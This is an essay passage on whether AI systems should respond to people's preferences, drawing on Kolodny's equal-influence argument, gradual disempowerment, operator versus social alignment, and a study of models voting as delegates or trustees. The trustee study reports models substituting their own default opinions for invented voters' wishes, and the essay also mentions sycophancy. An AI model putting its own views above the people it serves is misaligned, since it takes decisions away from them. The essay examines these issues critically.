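Indirect responsiveness can be more durable than direct responsiveness. A developer can stop a chatbot from following users' requests by adding one line to its instructions, whereas a law that reflects public opinion may take years to repeal. Some spurious agreement is durable too. For example, a company and the public both want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to poison a reservoir, and neither is likely to change its mind.

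The point about robustness also does not refute the view that only results matter. Anyone who cares about results also cares about future results, and can value influence as protection against worse results later. To reject the view, one has to hold that influence matters even when good results are guaranteed.

### A claim to equal influence

The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds this view. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) asks what can be said for democracy, and his first answer is "Not that it gives people what they want." His 2023 book develops the argument. In *The Pecking Order*, a short account of it, Kolodny (2024) argues that a fair distribution of goods is not enough.

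Wilson (2024) sets out the reasoning in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book. Even if a state provided everyone with all the goods they have a claim to, and used force only where it was justified, most people would still think that it had something to justify, because it places some people above others. Kolodny explains this by a *claim against inferiority*, a claim not to be subordinate to other people through differences in power, authority or regard. *Equal Influence* helps to meet this claim by requiring that everyone subject to such power has an equal opportunity to influence how others use it.

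If Kolodny is right, spurious responsiveness can't satisfy the claim, however closely outputs match preferences. In Braham's example, a slave who always wants what his master wants is still a slave. Indirect responsiveness can sometimes satisfy the claim. Kolodny thinks citizens who don't direct officials themselves still avoid subordination if they have equal influence over a body that controls the officials. That body must be able to choose who holds office, overrule officials and give them instructions that they follow.

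In the media example, the public has none of these powers over the developer. The public's influence is real, but three quarters of it passes through a company that listens by choice. A regression can't distinguish this from influence that the public could enforce.

Slopes also measure the influence people have, whereas Kolodny's principle concerns their *opportunity* to have it. If two groups can submit feedback equally easily but only one does, their slopes will differ even though the principle has not been violated.

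### Does the claim apply to a private company?

Kolodny accepts that inequalities of power matter less when they are episodic, escapable, or limited in the matters they cover. States are hard to leave and decide a great deal, but AI systems vary in whether they meet these conditions.

| System | Can people avoid it? | What is at stake? | Claim to equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several consumer chatbots | Yes, by switching | The answers a user gets | Weak |
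| A hiring model that most employers use | Hardly | Who gets an interview | Fairly strong |
| A welfare agency's assistant | Only by giving up its help | Access to public benefits | Strong, mainly against the agency |

A newspaper's readers have no claim to an equal vote on its editorials, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's users would have such a claim over its outputs if they can easily switch to a competitor. The claim is stronger if the competitors all build on the same model, or if the system affects people who never chose to use it, like the neighbour in OpenAI's example of a manipulative letter.

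Private ownership alone doesn't defeat the argument, since Kolodny's book also covers the workplace. Wilson points to a further principle, *Least Discretion*, under which officials should have no more discretion than the purpose of their office requires. He thinks it affects whether firms, as well as states, can avoid objectionable hierarchy. In an AI company, the principle would count against staff promoting their own politics through a widely used chatbot, even if most users happened to agree with them.

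Giving everyone a vote on a model's behaviour is only one possible remedy. In *Replies*, a response to critics, Kolodny considers inequalities that arise from a society's "material and symbolic frameworks". People could have equal influence over these frameworks, or society could change them so that they no longer give some people greater power or standing. For AI, changing the framework might mean making it easy to switch providers, so that no company has much power over its users.

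The best defence of judging a system by its results is to ask what is wrong with hierarchy if nobody is worse off. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) questions whether Kolodny has an adequate answer. As Wilson explains, Kolodny mainly tries to show that people already object to hierarchy, because their ordinary convictions about matters such as discrimination are hard to explain otherwise. That argument won't persuade someone willing to give up those convictions.

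Kolodny also acknowledges that something short of democracy, such as equal consideration of everyone's interests, might be enough. A developer could in principle consider everyone's interests equally without letting anyone influence it. That seems sufficient for a chatbot that people can easily stop using. If they can't stop using it, they need a way to check that the developer is considering everyone's interests equally and to make it change course if it isn't, which would give them influence.

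### If institutions no longer need people

A developer that needs customers has a reason to listen to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies depend on such reasons, and that AI could remove them. People steer economies and states deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also serve people because they need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important influence, and think people overlook it because they have never seen institutions without it.

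In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, people would lose much of their power as customers as well as workers, and a strike would threaten no one. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

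None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. Companies that insisted on human oversight would simply lose business to those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this and wanted to vote to stop it, their means of resisting would weaken just when they needed them, because the companies gaining from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

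People might also live on income from shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep them prosperous, but expect them to lose their say over the economy as AI systems make more of the decisions. That prediction is less convincing for shareholders, who can vote on who runs a company, than for people on government payments. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could closely supervise AI labour, given its speed, scale and complexity.

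History suggests that depending on people doesn't guarantee treating them decently, since slave plantations depended entirely on the work of people they abused. Dependence isn't always necessary for decent treatment either, since governments court pensioners who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues make the more modest claim that, in the past, reliance on people left them some influence and caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse eventually.

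When those in power depend on people, those people seem to gain bargaining power, which they still have to turn into rights and votes. AI could remove the bargaining power and leave the votes in place, and it is unclear how long the votes would still count. Oil states are an imperfect comparison. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens' wages.

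Researchers can test the mechanism on a small scale, though this can't show what would happen in an economy that no longer needed people. Public agencies and companies automate at different times. A researcher could estimate how strongly each one's decisions vary with the preferences of its staff and customers, before and after automation, and compare the change with that in similar organisations that haven't automated yet. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, staff and customers should lose the most influence where automation has gone furthest. Tracking who belongs to the groups that can settle a decision, as RAND's researchers propose, would also help.

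Satisfaction surveys could miss such a decline, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could help hide it. Even a clear decline within organisations would confirm only part of their argument, because they also argue that losses in the economy would spread to culture and the state and become effectively irreversible.

### Serving the operator or serving society

Even if people ought to have influence, an AI system shouldn't necessarily do more of what any particular person wants. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues society's goals and considers everyone it affects. Their "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which is broader than Anthropic's use of the word. Their "direct" refers to whose goals the system pursues, not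 the route by which a preference has influence.

In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out applicants' race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so it doesn't do what Ted, its operator, wanted. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, but it also increases political polarisation, and Mark carries on regardless.

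The problem with Mark's system is that it responds to his wishes very well. Suppose each extra unit of engagement benefits Mark by 3 and harms everyone else by 5. A system that follows his wishes twice as strongly then does twice as much net harm.

There is still a good case for serving the operator. A tool that does what its owner asks is predictable, and the law can punish owners who misuse it, as it does with cars. Korinek and Balwit agree that existing rules should bind developers and operators, but also want new rules that apply to AI systems themselves. Better engineering wouldn't help with Mark, because his system already does what he designed it to do.

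Social alignment has the opposite weakness, because society has no single set of goals. Korinek and Balwit concede that the ideal is out of reach and settle for a ranking that leaves some outcomes unranked. A developer could then fill the gaps with its own opinions and call the result social alignment.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a question of governance. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", and wants institutions that let affected people contest the answer. For instance, the communities most affected by crime-prediction software have the least opportunity to correct it. A study that reported only the software's responsiveness to the police would leave out those communities.

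### Following people's wishes or judging their interests

A system that serves only one person can still go wrong by following that person's wishes. Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who votes as constituents would, from a *trustee*, who uses independent judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, arguing that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. A sycophantic chatbot is an extreme delegate, because it gives people the agreement they want now instead of the accurate information they will need later.

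Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on four older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored how well the voter would fare after a yes and after a no, in the short and the long term. One version of the method then combined the scores:

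value of a vote = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

The trustee chooses the vote with the higher value. If a yes scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no scores 60 and 50, the trustee votes yes whenever *w* is below 0.6. Another version scored six consecutive five-year periods and gave later ones less weight.

On policies without expert agreement, such as immigration, trustees that favoured the long term voted more often for the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with this default rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet, from 65 to 78 for Claude Haiku, from 63 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 62 to 73 for GPT-4o mini. The increase came mainly from trustees representing Republican and low-income voters.

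| Invented voters | Delegate's votes that match the model's default | Trustee's votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points to 24, so the trustees' votes depended about a third as much on the voter's party. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59 to 92 percent.

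The evidence for trustees comes from five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Delegates voted to restrict carbon emissions on behalf of 75 percent of voters, and trustees did so on behalf of nearly all of them. When voting on behalf of Republicans, delegates matched the experts' view 68 percent of the time and trustees 87 percent.

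But on all five topics, every model's default already matched the experts' position. The trustees may have reasoned well about voters' interests, or they may have repeated the model's opinion, as they seem to have done on immigration. A researcher would need topics on which the model's default is wrong to separate these explanations. GPT-4o mini was an exception. As a trustee, it agreed with the experts slightly less often on average, and its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

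Nobody knows how well the delegates represented anyone either, because the voters were invented. Fulay and colleagues want future researchers to use real people and to ask whether those people would accept a trustee at all.

Even a good trustee would raise Kolodny's worry, because widespread use would give the companies providing the models a great deal of power over other people's decisions. Fulay and colleagues say that a system should at least make it explicit when it puts its own judgement first. A user could then choose a delegate for her vote and a trustee for her pension, and the model would use its own judgement about her pension because she had decided that it should.

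### Standards instead of preferences

Delegates and trustees both start from what is good or desirable for one person. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024) argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, change them over time, and want different things in different contexts. Sometimes they can't rank two values. Adding up many people's preferences creates a further problem, because the total may track neither their welfare nor what is morally acceptable.

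A homework tutor shows the appeal of this view. A pupil may want the answers, her parents may want high marks, and the company may want her to keep using the product. A good tutor helps her learn, even when that doesn't fully satisfy any of these preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Other systems would have other standards, so society wouldn't need to agree on one set of values for all AI.

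But somebody has to write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate and agree on them, though people have unequal power in a negotiation. A company that can walk away may get better terms than claimants who need the service. What people want would still affect the outputs indirectly, through the standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that judging what a tutor ought to do is different from saying what one would like from it. A pupil can want the answers and still agree that a tutor shouldn't simply hand them over. Researchers studying such a system would therefore need to ask people both questions and measure influence on the standards separately from influence on individual answers. If everyone agrees that a welfare assistant should tell claimants the true error rate, the rate it gives shouldn't depend on what a claimant hopes to hear,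 so the right slope for that part of the answer is zero.
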